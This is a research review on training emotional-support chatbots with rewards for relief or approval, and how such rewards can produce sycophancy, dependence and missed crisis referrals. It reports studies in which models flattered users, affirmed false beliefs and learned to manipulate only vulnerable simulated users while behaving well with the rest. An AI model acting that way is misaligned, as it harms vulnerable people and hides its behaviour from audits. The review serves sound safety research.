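Several systems reward reply quality or strategy choice, and their results are more useful for learning how to correct a bias toward certain strategies than for judging the effects of rewarding relief. Zhao and colleagues had language models play seeker and supporter and explore different strategies at each turn, while a judge model scored the replies for empathy, information, human-likeness and strategy. They built 423 dialogues from 100 starting ones, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair. Compared with the original models, bias fell slightly for LLaMA (1.18 to 1.11) and more for Qwen (2.47 to 1.92). For Gemma, it rose from 1.33 to 1.54 when they updated the whole model, but fell to 1.23 when they trained only a small set of added parameters. The same training data can therefore make the mix of strategies more or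 less balanced, depending on the model and the training method.

In *Convert Language Model into a Value-based Strategic Planner*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small planner, straQ*, to estimate the long-term value of each strategy. In the version that human raters liked best, GPT-4 set the reward by scoring each message from 0 to 5. With this planner, a LLaMA model's bias fell from 1.61 to 0.57. In most categories, the planner chose the human supporter's strategy more often than a model trained by imitation, which never correctly chose to give information.

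But a model that uses a balanced mix of strategies can still explore the seeker's problem poorly. In the accompanying sample conversation, a seeker says that a drinking problem has been hurting their marriage. The model guided by straQ* restates this, then says how hard it must be. When the seeker mentions cutting down, it tells them to be proud of themselves. GPT-4 scores the three replies 3, 4 and 5. None of them contains a question, so it remains unclear how much the seeker still drinks. The model without the planner asks to hear more about the drinking, but then keeps asking the seeker to confirm its summaries.

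Wang and colleagues count restatement as exploration and reassurance as action, so they call the planner's sequence a perfect progression through the stages. Counting the reassurances before the first exploratory question would have flagged this conversation.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, do plot strategies turn by turn. Their system, AFlow, searches through possible conversations and credits earlier choices for the good replies that follow. Its judge scores the same four qualities as Zhao and colleagues' judge, with strategy counted double. The trained model uses all eight strategies and moves from exploring to acting much as human supporters do, which is good evidence against a collapse into reassurance. However, Zou and colleagues compare the model with human dialogues and not with itself before training, so the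 plot can't show what training changed.

A developer can also reward strategy choice or problem-solving directly. *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards both the accuracy of the chosen strategy and a suitable level of confidence in it. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores emotional improvement and the feasibility of the seeker's plan from 0 to 4 each, then divides the sum by 8. Relief without a plan can earn at most 0.5, which removes the incentive to stop at comforting the seeker. However, full relief with no plan still earns the same reward as half marks on both.

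### Evidence from rewards for approval

There is stronger evidence about a related signal, whether users like a reply. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One of several changes in the update was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

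OpenAI's account can't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it shows how ordinary testing can miss the problem. The update did well in offline evaluations and user trials. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of feedback by training models on positive and negative ratings from simulated users, including in therapy-like conversations. The models learned harmful ways to win good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, a model could learn to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An audit that averages over all seekers could easily miss this, so a developer should also audit vulnerable groups separately.

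In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to write more warmly, using imitation rather than a reward. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they were more likely to affirm a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness. Models trained to sound colder did not become less accurate in the same way, which suggests that warmth, rather than further training in general, was responsible. A reward for relief might cause the same problem if it makes a model warmer, but no one has shown this by measuring a model's accuracy before and after such training.

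A thumbs-up records whether someone approved of the reply, not whether their distress fell. Someone may like a flattering answer and feel no better, or feel relieved after a hard conversation they didn't enjoy. In Crisis Text Line's survey, far more people called the conversation helpful than reported feeling less depressed. Rewarding approval and rewarding reduced distress therefore won't always train a policy toward the same replies. The two rewards are most likely to favor the same reply when it pleases the seeker right away, and agreeing with what she already believes is one of the easiest ways to please her.

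### When validation is the help, and when it becomes agreement

This doesn't mean that an agent should validate less and advise more. Someone who is grieving may only want to be understood, and there may be nothing to solve. Cutrona and Russell (1990) argued in *Type of Social Support and Specific Stress* that support works best when it matches the problem. In their theory, people mainly need emotional support for problems they can't control and benefit more from practical help with problems they can. This is a useful starting point but not a rule, since many problems have parts a person can control and parts they can't. The seeker whose hours were cut can't control her employer, but she may be able to look for other work.

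Advice also has drawbacks. Goldsmith and Fitch (1997), in *The Normative Context of Advice as Social Support*, used observations and interviews to show that the same advice can seem caring or intrusive. It can imply that the seeker hasn't thought of the obvious, or that the supporter wants the conversation to end. An agent that opens with five tips for better sleep may be as premature as one that promises things will improve.

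An increase in validation after training isn't bad in itself, so the audit should also take into account what each seeker wanted. This is possible with RLVER because its simulated users have scripted needs. Wang and colleagues tested RLVER on 12 scenarios in which the user wants someone to listen and 15 in which the user wants useful advice. If validation rises only in the listening scenarios, the policy has probably learned to match support to need, but if it rises equally in both kinds, the policy has probably learned to validate everyone. There are so few scenarios of each kind that a developer would need to write more before trusting the difference. With real seekers, the agent can ask whether they want to talk the problem through or look for a way forward.

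Validation turns into agreement when the supporter endorses a claim or a plan and not just the feeling. A supporter who says "It makes sense that you felt betrayed when she didn't call" accepts the seeker's reaction, but one who says "She betrayed you" accepts the seeker's account of someone else's motives, which the supporter cannot check. When a seeker says that everyone would be better off without her, a supporter can acknowledge her pain and still challenge the belief.

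RLVER's training scenarios make this distinction less clear when the user wants to hear that she wasn't at fault. A developer can test whether the model has learned to agree with users by writing pairs of opening messages that express the same hurt but describe different facts. In one, the user's sister stopped speaking to her for no apparent reason. In the other, it happened after the user read the sister's diary aloud at dinner. A good supporter can be equally kind in both conversations, but shouldn't be equally quick to say that the user did nothing wrong. If the trained model is equally quick to say so in both, and the original model wasn't, training has taught it to agree.

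## Testing whether relief turns into dependence

An audit of replies can show that a model has learned to soothe people, but not what happens to a seeker who keeps coming back for comfort. Suppose someone asks the agent every night whether her friends are tired of her. Each night it reasonably answers that nothing she has described suggests they are. She feels better and goes to sleep. The next day a friend is slow to answer a message, and by evening she needs to ask again. Clinicians call this excessive reassurance-seeking, which means repeatedly asking for comfort one has already received.

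### How reassurance can keep a worry going

People tend to repeat whatever takes away something unpleasant, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. Asking for reassurance relieves a person's doubt for a while, so she is more likely to ask again when the doubt returns. Because she always asks before the doubt has had time to fade, she never learns that it might have faded by itself. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, asking a partner "Are you sure I locked the door?" can serve the same purpose as going back to check. Therapists often treat this by helping the patient leave the question unanswered until the anxiety passes. The patient's distress may rise first, so a reward for relief within the conversation would count against the treatment.

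Salkovskis and Warwick (1986) applied this account to health anxiety in *Morbid preoccupations, health anxiety and reassurance*, using single-case studies in which reassurance brought relief but the anxiety and the urge to ask returned. Lucock, Morley and colleagues (1997) followed a larger group in *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy*. Patients' worry fell immediately after a doctor examined their stomachs with a camera and told them that nothing serious was wrong. Among those with high health anxiety, it rose again within days and was still raised a year later, while less anxious patients generally stayed reassured. A rating taken as they left the clinic would not have shown this difference.

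In interviews for *Why do people seek reassurance and check repeatedly?*, Parrish and Radomsky (2010) found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder mostly sought reassurance about general threats such as fire or theft, whereas people with depression asked more about social threats such as losing someone's support. In *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection*, Starr and Davila (2008) pooled the research on depression and found a correlation of about 0.3 between reassurance-seeking and depression, and a weaker one between reassurance-seeking and rejection by others. These correlations don't show whether the reassurance-seeking came before the depression or rejection.

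All of this research concerns reassurance from people. Friends get tired of answering the same question, and their impatience can hurt the seeker, but it also limits the habit of asking. A chatbot can answer with the same warmth however often it is asked. This could help the seeker by sparing them rejection, but it could also harm them by removing that limit.

### What relief adds up to over many sessions

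Let $a_i$ be the seeker's distress at the start of session $i$ and $b_i$ her distress at the end. If she has $n$ sessions, the falls within them add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)=(a_1-b_n)+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(a_{i+1}-b_i)$$

The right-hand side contains the same scores, regrouped so that the end of each session stands next to the start of the following one. Total relief therefore equals the first score minus the last, plus every rise between sessions (any further improvement between sessions counts as a negative rise). Here are two invented seekers:

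| Seeker | Sessions | Total relief within sessions | Rises between sessions | First score minus last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes from 4 to 2 each time, then relapses fully | 10 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Goes from 4 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The agent receives almost seven times as much reward from the seeker who relapses, though she ends up worse off. Even her net gain of 2 overstates her improvement, because it uses her score at the end of the tenth session. If she relapses once more, she will be back at 4 by the next day and the gain will be zero.

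Training a policy on separate conversations leaves out the rises in distress between them. The developer chooses which conversations to include and how distressed each seeker is at the start, so lowering a seeker's distress from 4 to 2 earns 2 points whether or not she later relapses. The policy may still learn replies whose effect wears off, if those give the largest immediate drop, but it earns no extra reward when the effect fades.

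When users return, a reward that is neutral about relapse can end up favoring it. A developer who retrains on logged conversations gets ten examples from the first seeker and three from the second, so the replies that suited the first count for more. A developer who chooses between two models by total relief per user would pick the model whose users relapse, by 20 to 3. Averaging over conversations still favors that model, by 2 to 1. If the training episode covers all of a seeker's sessions, reinforcement learning directly rewards the policy for causing the rises in distress. Discounting later sessions doesn't solve this, since at a factor of 0.9 per session the totals are still about 13.0 and 2.7.

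A rise in distress between sessions doesn't prove that the agent caused a relapse. A seeker whose employer keeps cutting her hours has a new reason to be upset each week. People also open a support chat when they feel bad, so their distress will be high at the start of a session even if their lives are improving. Measuring distress on a date that doesn't depend on when the seeker talks to the agent avoids this second problem.

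In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) make the general case that ratings of single conversations capture relief and comfort but miss slower effects such as dependence and withdrawal from other people. They rely on other researchers' studies and do not blame training alone.

Rewards designed for companionship are just as short-term. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion model with one reward for empathy and another for sounding human. In emotional conversations, a reply earns a point only if it beats a reference reply of middling quality written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In small talk, a reward model trained to tell human writing from machine writing scores how human the reply seems. They asked pairs of annotators to chat for four or five days so that the model could imitate growing familiarity, but neither reward would fall if a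 user began to prefer the companion to her friends.

### A trial of warmer and colder chatbots

The closest thing to a test of such rewards on people is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who began, 1,820 reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

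They controlled the chatbot's manner with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a behavior. Added, it made the model relationship-seeking: it joked, simulated emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in getting closer to the user. Subtracted, it made the model cold and formal. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths, and also to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy. The table shows the average differences between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions:

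| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

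(Points are hundredths of the full scale.)

Mood was the outcome closest to a distress-reduction reward, because participants rated it immediately before and after talking. A developer choosing between the two kinds of model on that measure would have picked the relationship-seeking one. Its users felt slightly better after each conversation, became sadder when the conversations stopped, and were no healthier a month later. This is the best evidence so far that selecting for relief within a session can favor attachment without lasting benefit, although choosing between finished models isn't the same as training one.

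The mood advantage also faded over the month, as did the model's appeal. At the first session, people found relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate relationship-seeking strength of 0.5, and the strongest setting put people off. A policy optimized for immediate appeal could therefore end up near the strength that produces the most attachment without seeming extravagantly affectionate. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28.

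They also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of developing dependency. It appeared in 23.0% of participants. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern (one-sided p = 0.025). When relationship-seeking versions were combined with emotional topics, there was about one more for every 11 people. They measured "wanting" by the trend in answers to a single question about sadness, and it rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The pattern is a warning sign and doesn't establish dependence, since people could fit it without having neglected a friend or tried to cut down.

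The trial also cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement. Kirk and colleagues found that sycophantic answers on a standard test rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest, though these settings covered a slightly wider range than those used with participants. Some of the participants' attachment could come from the companion agreeing with them.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

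In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Of the 2,539 people enrolled, 981 (39%) remained at the end. People who missed three days in a row were among those excluded, so the results describe people who used ChatGPT regularly and were paid $100 to do so.

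The more emotional design did not produce more dependence. Compared with people who used text, those who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence, and those who used the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower. Personal topics lowered the score by 0.06 points compared with freely chosen ones. All three differences are small, and scores were low to begin with, at 1.45 on average.

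Two choices in the analysis make these results hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, although people with the engaging voice spent longer talking (6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 for text). If a design creates dependence partly by getting people to talk longer, the adjustment removes that part of its effect. They also measured baseline dependence after a week of use, since people can't report depending on a chatbot they haven't used, so the baseline includes any dependence that formed in the first week.

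Each additional standard deviation of daily time with the chatbot was associated with 0.10 points more dependence, along with more loneliness and less contact with other people. But Fang and colleagues did not randomize how long people used the chatbot, and lonely people may simply talk longer. Loneliness and socializing both fell very slightly across the whole sample, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both declines.

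*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people drift into emotional support while using a chatbot for something else, and then come to prefer it. Its main evidence comes from the same 981 people, who were asked at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. After a month of personal conversations, the preference for humans had dropped by 10.3% and the preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. With freely chosen topics, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%, and with non-personal topics they were negligible.

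The people assigned personal topics shifted their preferences furthest toward AI, yet scored lower on emotional dependence than those who chose their own topics. These results are compatible because someone can decide that a chatbot is good to confide in without craving it. The shift might also be an early step toward replacing friends, but Shi and colleagues did not measure whether anyone confided in friends less often.

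The two trials' results on emotional conversation seem to conflict. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with political ones, and the gap grew over the month. But half of their reliance measure covers whether participants used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice, and advice about a quarrel with a partner is easier to act on than a debate about UK policy. They don't report that emotional topics made participants sadder at the end of the week, an outcome closer to what Fang and colleagues measured.

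Experiments on flattery have been even shorter. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with a model that either took their side or didn't. When the model took their side, people became more sure that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This supports the worry that agreement brings people back, but although the title refers to dependence, an intention to return after one conversation doesn't establish it.

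### People who chose to use a chatbot

Randomly assigning chatbots to participants makes it possible to identify causes, but a study that requires daily use can't show whether participants would otherwise have stayed away, which matters most for judging dependence. Most participants are also not the people most likely to be at risk. In the sample recruited by Kirk and colleagues, only 4% already used AI daily for companionship or emotional support. Studies of people who chose to use chatbots include those with an established habit, but they don't show what the habit caused.

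The longest follow-up is *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them (37.1%) again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with people. The analysis corrects statistically for selective dropout, but such corrections rely on assumptions about why people leave. Two surveys a year apart also can't show what happened in between. A user may have lost touch with friends because of the companion, or turned to the companion after losing those friends through a move or a breakup.

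Of the 439 who came back, 108, nearly a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether within a year. This is evidence against the idea that chatbot companionship is generally hard to give up, but it doesn't show how hard the other 331 would have found it to stop, or anything about the 743 who didn't answer.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the companion paper to the OpenAI and MIT trial, also examined ordinary use. A small group of users had most of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. Averaging over all users would dilute any effect on this group. However, the association between heavy use and dependence is ambiguous in the same way as the association with time spent in the trial.

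*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) combines the two approaches. In the study, 110 people who already used AI companions were assigned to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks, and about three quarters stayed to the end. With this design, researchers can observe likely users forming a new relationship, but weekly sessions leave little room for compulsive use.

### What the measures capture

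Fang and colleagues adapted their dependence scale from a questionnaire about dependence on other people, replacing references to the other person with "chatbot". They kept only the part on craving, which covers distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot. They used a second questionnaire to measure excessive use and its consequences.

Existing dependence scales, including the two questionnaires that Fang and colleagues drew on, may not match what users mean by dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who considered themselves dependent did not score as dependent on these scales. They described constant use, efficiency and handing over tasks, and when asked whether they used chatbots to manage their feelings, they typically answered 2 out of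 5. The scales may miss a practical kind of dependence, or people may use the word loosely. Either way, a low score on a craving scale can't rule out every kind of reliance.

Some items in an index of attachment can measure harmless things, such as feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues averaged 68.2 out of 100 on this item, and the score was high even with the colder versions. A support agent can reasonably aim for this comfort, so including it in the index makes good conversations look risky.

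Behavior is harder to fake, but can be just as ambiguous. At the end of their study, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye were sadder about the conversations ending. But goodbyes were also common with the coldest version, so on average participants said goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions no more often than to the relationship-avoiding ones. People may say goodbye out of fondness, politeness or a wish to end an awkward acquaintance properly.

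Return visits are also hard to interpret. A seeker may come back because the agent helped, because it didn't, or because she can't stop. To tell these apart, a developer needs to know whether she tried to stay away, what she put off to talk to the agent, and how she coped when the service was down. Distress during an outage is informative mainly if it lasts or disrupts her day.

Transcripts can supply some of the evidence. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They labeled signs of overreliance, such as deferring to the chatbot's judgment, separately from signs of harm. At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of conversations, and observable harm appeared in 10.5%. A developer who counted every sign of overreliance as harm would therefore flag most of these conversations.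 Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring combinations of signs instead.

Openly available language models detected 12 of the 14 overreliance behaviors satisfactorily in at least one setup, so a developer could monitor for them without sending private conversations to another company. But a transcript can't show that a user canceled a dinner unless the user mentions it. Many of the donated histories were also too short to show dependence developing. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, the median history spanned about two and a half hours.

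Contact with other people is the measure closest to the harm at issue. Fang and colleagues used a six-item questionnaire about how often people see family and friends and can rely on them. It won't detect when someone still sees a friend but no longer tells them anything important. A developer should also ask whom the seeker last confided in, and whether she would have told someone else if the agent hadn't been there.

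### Evidence that chatbots help

Some people do get closer to others through a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which chatbot users became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than people who received no intervention. Both large trials lack such a comparison group, though it can't show whether the chatbot helped more than another form of support would have. Milton and colleagues also cite a study of long-term use in which people grew more attached to the chatbot but largely kept up their human relationships.

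Users' accounts suggest how relief might turn into dependence. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analyzed Reddit discussions in which people valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged or burdening anyone. Some used the chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation they planned to have with someone. Others worried about becoming dependent. People who post on Reddit about chatbots aren't typical users, so these accounts show what can happen but not how often.

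Milton and colleagues consider dependence on AI real, but they warn, citing other researchers, that applying the symptoms of substance addiction to chatbot use risks treating some of it as a disorder when it isn't one. This is a good reason not to diagnose frequent users, but it isn't evidence that dependence doesn't occur. A developer also doesn't need a new diagnosis to care whether an agent is taking the place of someone's friends.

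### The experiment nobody has run

No study described here randomized the training reward and then measured dependence in people. Kirk and colleagues randomized a steering vector, Fang and colleagues randomized voices and topics, and Cheng and colleagues randomized whether the model took the user's side. Williams and colleagues varied the feedback used in training, but their users were simulated. The idea that rewarding reduced distress makes people dependent therefore remains a hypothesis. The evidence supports two of its steps. Some behaviors that make people feel better in the moment also increase attachment, and rewards can teach models to win good ratings in harmful ways.

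To test the whole chain, researchers would train two policies from the same model, one on relief at the end of each conversation and the other on a rating taken on a fixed later date. They would then randomly assign people to the policies, let them talk as much or as little as they liked, and compare dependence and human contact months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one Kirk and colleagues found in their dependency pattern, roughly 21% against 25%, they would need about 1,500 people per policy at the end of the study. If they lost as large a share of participants as the OpenAI and MIT trial did, they would have to enroll nearly 4,000 per policy.

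## Making the agent refer people in crisis to human help

Dependence takes weeks or months to develop, but a supporter may have only one conversation in which to notice that someone is thinking about suicide. With the seeker who no longer sees the point, a reward for reduced distress can favor comforting her over asking directly about suicide, because the question may not make her feel any better by the end of the chat. A referral can earn even less reward, because she may think the agent wants to get rid of her if it gives her the number of a crisis line.

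Referring her needlessly also has drawbacks. If she only meant that she sees no point in staying in the job, a crisis-line number would interrupt a useful conversation about work, and she might be more guarded the next time she feels low. Training therefore has to teach the agent to ask when the meaning is unclear, refer people who need crisis help, and otherwise continue the conversation.

### What clinicians do

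Clinical procedures differ in detail, but they usually include these steps:

1. Notice possible signs of risk, such as hopelessness or feeling like a burden.
2. Ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide.
3. Assess how urgent the danger is: whether she intends to act, has a plan or has made an attempt before.
4. Make a safety plan with her.
5. Hand her over warmly, which means staying with her until another person has taken over.
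6. Follow up to find out whether she got help and how she is.

The wording of a question about suicide matters, because "You're not thinking of suicide, are you?" invites the person to say no. A safety plan is a short written list that the person can use when suicidal thoughts return. Stanley and Brown's (2012) version covers the person's warning signs, things they can do alone, people and places that distract them, people they can ask for help, professionals to contact, and ways to make their surroundings safer.

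A chatbot can notice that someone may be in crisis, ask about it, and help them write a plan. It can't accompany them to a clinic, but it can keep talking with them while they call a crisis line, which is closer to a warm handover than giving them the number and ending the chat.

### Whether asking does harm, and whether people use referrals

Studies have not found that asking about suicide puts the idea in someone's head, though many people worry that it will. Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, a randomized trial with 2,342 high-school students. Students whose survey asked about suicide were no more distressed than the other students, either immediately afterward or two days later. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal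 ideation?* and found no statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts in any of them.

This is good evidence that asking is safe, although researchers and clinicians asked the questions, and a chatbot's question in the middle of a conversation could feel different.

Many people don't use the referrals they get. In *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (2007), a team including Gould re-interviewed 380 of 1,085 suicidal callers within three weeks of their calls and concluded that crisis lines needed to improve their referrals. Follow-up seems to help. In a 2018 study of suicidal patients at US veterans' emergency departments, Stanley, Brown and colleagues compared usual care with a safety plan followed by phone calls. Over six months, 3.0% of patients who got the plan and calls showed suicidal behavior, compared with 5.3% of those who got usual care. The first group also had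 about twice the odds of attending an outpatient mental health appointment. The hospitals weren't randomized, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Neither study involved a chatbot, and people may well find a phone number on a screen easier to ignore than a follow-up call from a nurse.

### Setting a penalty for missed referrals

PPDPP's four-level reward gives −0.5 when the seeker feels the same and 0.5 when she feels better. If a referral leaves a suicidal seeker feeling the same, while soothing talk makes her feel better, the soothing talk earns a reward one point higher.

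A developer can add a penalty. If a detector catches a missed referral with probability $d$ and the policy then loses $\lambda$ points, soothing earns $0.5 - \lambda d$ on average. Referral earns more only when

$$-0.5 > 0.5 - \lambda d, \quad\text{or}\quad \lambda d > 1$$

With $d = 0.8$, the penalty must exceed 1.25. If the referral makes her feel worse and scores −1, the penalty must exceed 1.88.

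A detection rate of 0.8 is realistic for current judge models, at least on simulated conversations. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), four judge models detected between 77.4% and 84.9% of the chatbot failures that clinicians agreed could seriously harm someone, though these included failures other than missed referrals.

Detectors tend to miss the same kinds of message, so one with a high average detection rate can still miss most crises of a particular kind. Suppose three quarters of crises are explicit, and a detector catches 95% of those but only 35% of the indirect ones. Its average is still 80%. Referral is the better choice when the penalty multiplied by the detection rate exceeds 1. With a penalty of 1.5, the result is about 1.43 for explicit crises but only about 0.53 for indirect ones, so the policy would learn to soothe people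 in indirect crises instead of referring them. The penalty would have to exceed about 2.86 to make referral the better choice for them.

A larger penalty also leads to more needless referrals, because the detector flags some people who aren't in crisis. Referring someone increases the expected reward whenever the chance of a flag exceeds $1/\lambda$, whether or not the flag would be right. With a penalty of 2.86, the policy would refer anyone whose message had more than a 35% chance of being flagged, perhaps including someone who wrote "this deadline is killing me". Raising the penalty therefore can't make up for a poor detector. The developer can also penalize needless referrals, and can count a direct question as the right first response to an ambiguous message. A question burdens the seeker much less than an unnecessary handover, and the answer makes the next decision easier.

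### Rare cases in an average reward

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A dedicated support service would probably see a larger share. But suppose 0.15% of a developer's training conversations involve a crisis. With no penalty, a policy that soothes everyone in crisis instead of referring them raises its average reward by 0.0015. With a penalty of 5 and a detection rate of 0.8, it loses an average of 3 points per crisis, but its average reward across all conversations falls by only 0.0045. It could make up that loss by moving one ordinary conversation in 200 from "the same" to "better".

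GRPO reduces this dilution because it compares replies to the same message, so the advantages in a crisis conversation are as large as in any other. However, about 68% of randomly drawn batches of 256 conversations would contain no crisis. The developer can add more crises to the training set, and can also add near misses, such as the deadline message, so that the policy doesn't learn to refer everyone who sounds upset.

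The rarity of crises also affects how the system should respond to a flag. Among 100,000 users, 150 would show explicit signs. A detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 120 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly. OpenAI describes the same trade-off and accepts some false alarms to find more real cases. Nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong, so automatically transferring everyone flagged would overwhelm the people who take the calls, while asking a question first would add little burden.

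### Keeping the decision out of the reward

A policy trained on a reward can offset missed referrals by reducing distress enough elsewhere. A developer may therefore prefer a hard rule, in which a separate classifier checks the conversation for clear signs of danger. When it finds them, the system shows crisis resources or brings in a person, regardless of the policy's output. The developer can test and update the classifier without retraining the policy.

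OpenAI uses several layers of this kind. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that block replies that violate the model's safety training. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company announced that it would route some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer considering the context before answering.

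Classifiers also fail to detect some people in crisis. OpenAI acknowledged that some harmful content had got through, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, a review of AI safety for young people by Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), cites a study in which the best moderation system missed about one in three risky conversations between young people and generative AI.

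A hard rule can also discourage the policy from asking about suicide. If a "yes" triggers a handover, and the handover forfeits the reward for a better mood, the policy scores higher by keeping the conversation vague. The rule should therefore cover failures to ask as well as failures to refer, and the developer should judge both by what the seeker had already written. A rule is most useful for explicit danger, but the policy itself has to learn to ask a good question when a remark is ambiguous.

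### How chatbots do in simulated crises

Spring Health, a mental health care company, built VERA-MH, an open-source test in which language models play people at different levels of suicide risk. For the study by Bentley and colleagues, ten simulated users talked to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in 90 conversations of up to 20 turns. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected the risk, confirmed it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI. Under the rubric, chatbots also get lower ratings for detecting risk where there is none or repeating safety questions unnecessarily.

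The chatbot's most common serious failure was not asking questions to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. A GPT-4o judge found this failure in half of the conversations. Some of the simulated users were not at risk, so the share among those who were must be higher. In 23.3% of conversations, the chatbot failed to offer mental health resources and encourage the user to turn to someone they trust, and in 12.2% it gave no valid round-the-clock crisis resource. The judge was somewhat more lenient than the clinicians about asking and harsher about referral, so the finding about asking is more secure.

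Clinicians agreed with one another fairly well overall (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77), but less on guiding people to human care, where they disagreed 34% of the time. Across all five areas, the most common disagreement was one clinician seeing best practice where another saw a high potential for harm. A developer who uses a judge's verdicts on referral as a reward will therefore train the policy on some contested decisions.

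*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) expanded the test to 100 simulated users, including ten with no risk, and recommends two conversations of up to 30 turns with each. The judge model answers up to 35 narrow questions, mostly yes or no, and each answer determines the next question, so a developer can see which behavior caused a failure. The test ignores everything outside the text, including pop-ups and transfers to a person, so it can't show whether anyone would have reached help.

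The simulated users are public and don't change between runs, so a developer could also train a product to do well with those particular users. Spring Health reports that its own product's score rose from 76 to 82 after its teams worked on the weaknesses VERA-MH had revealed. The product may well have improved, but an independent test with new users would be better evidence.

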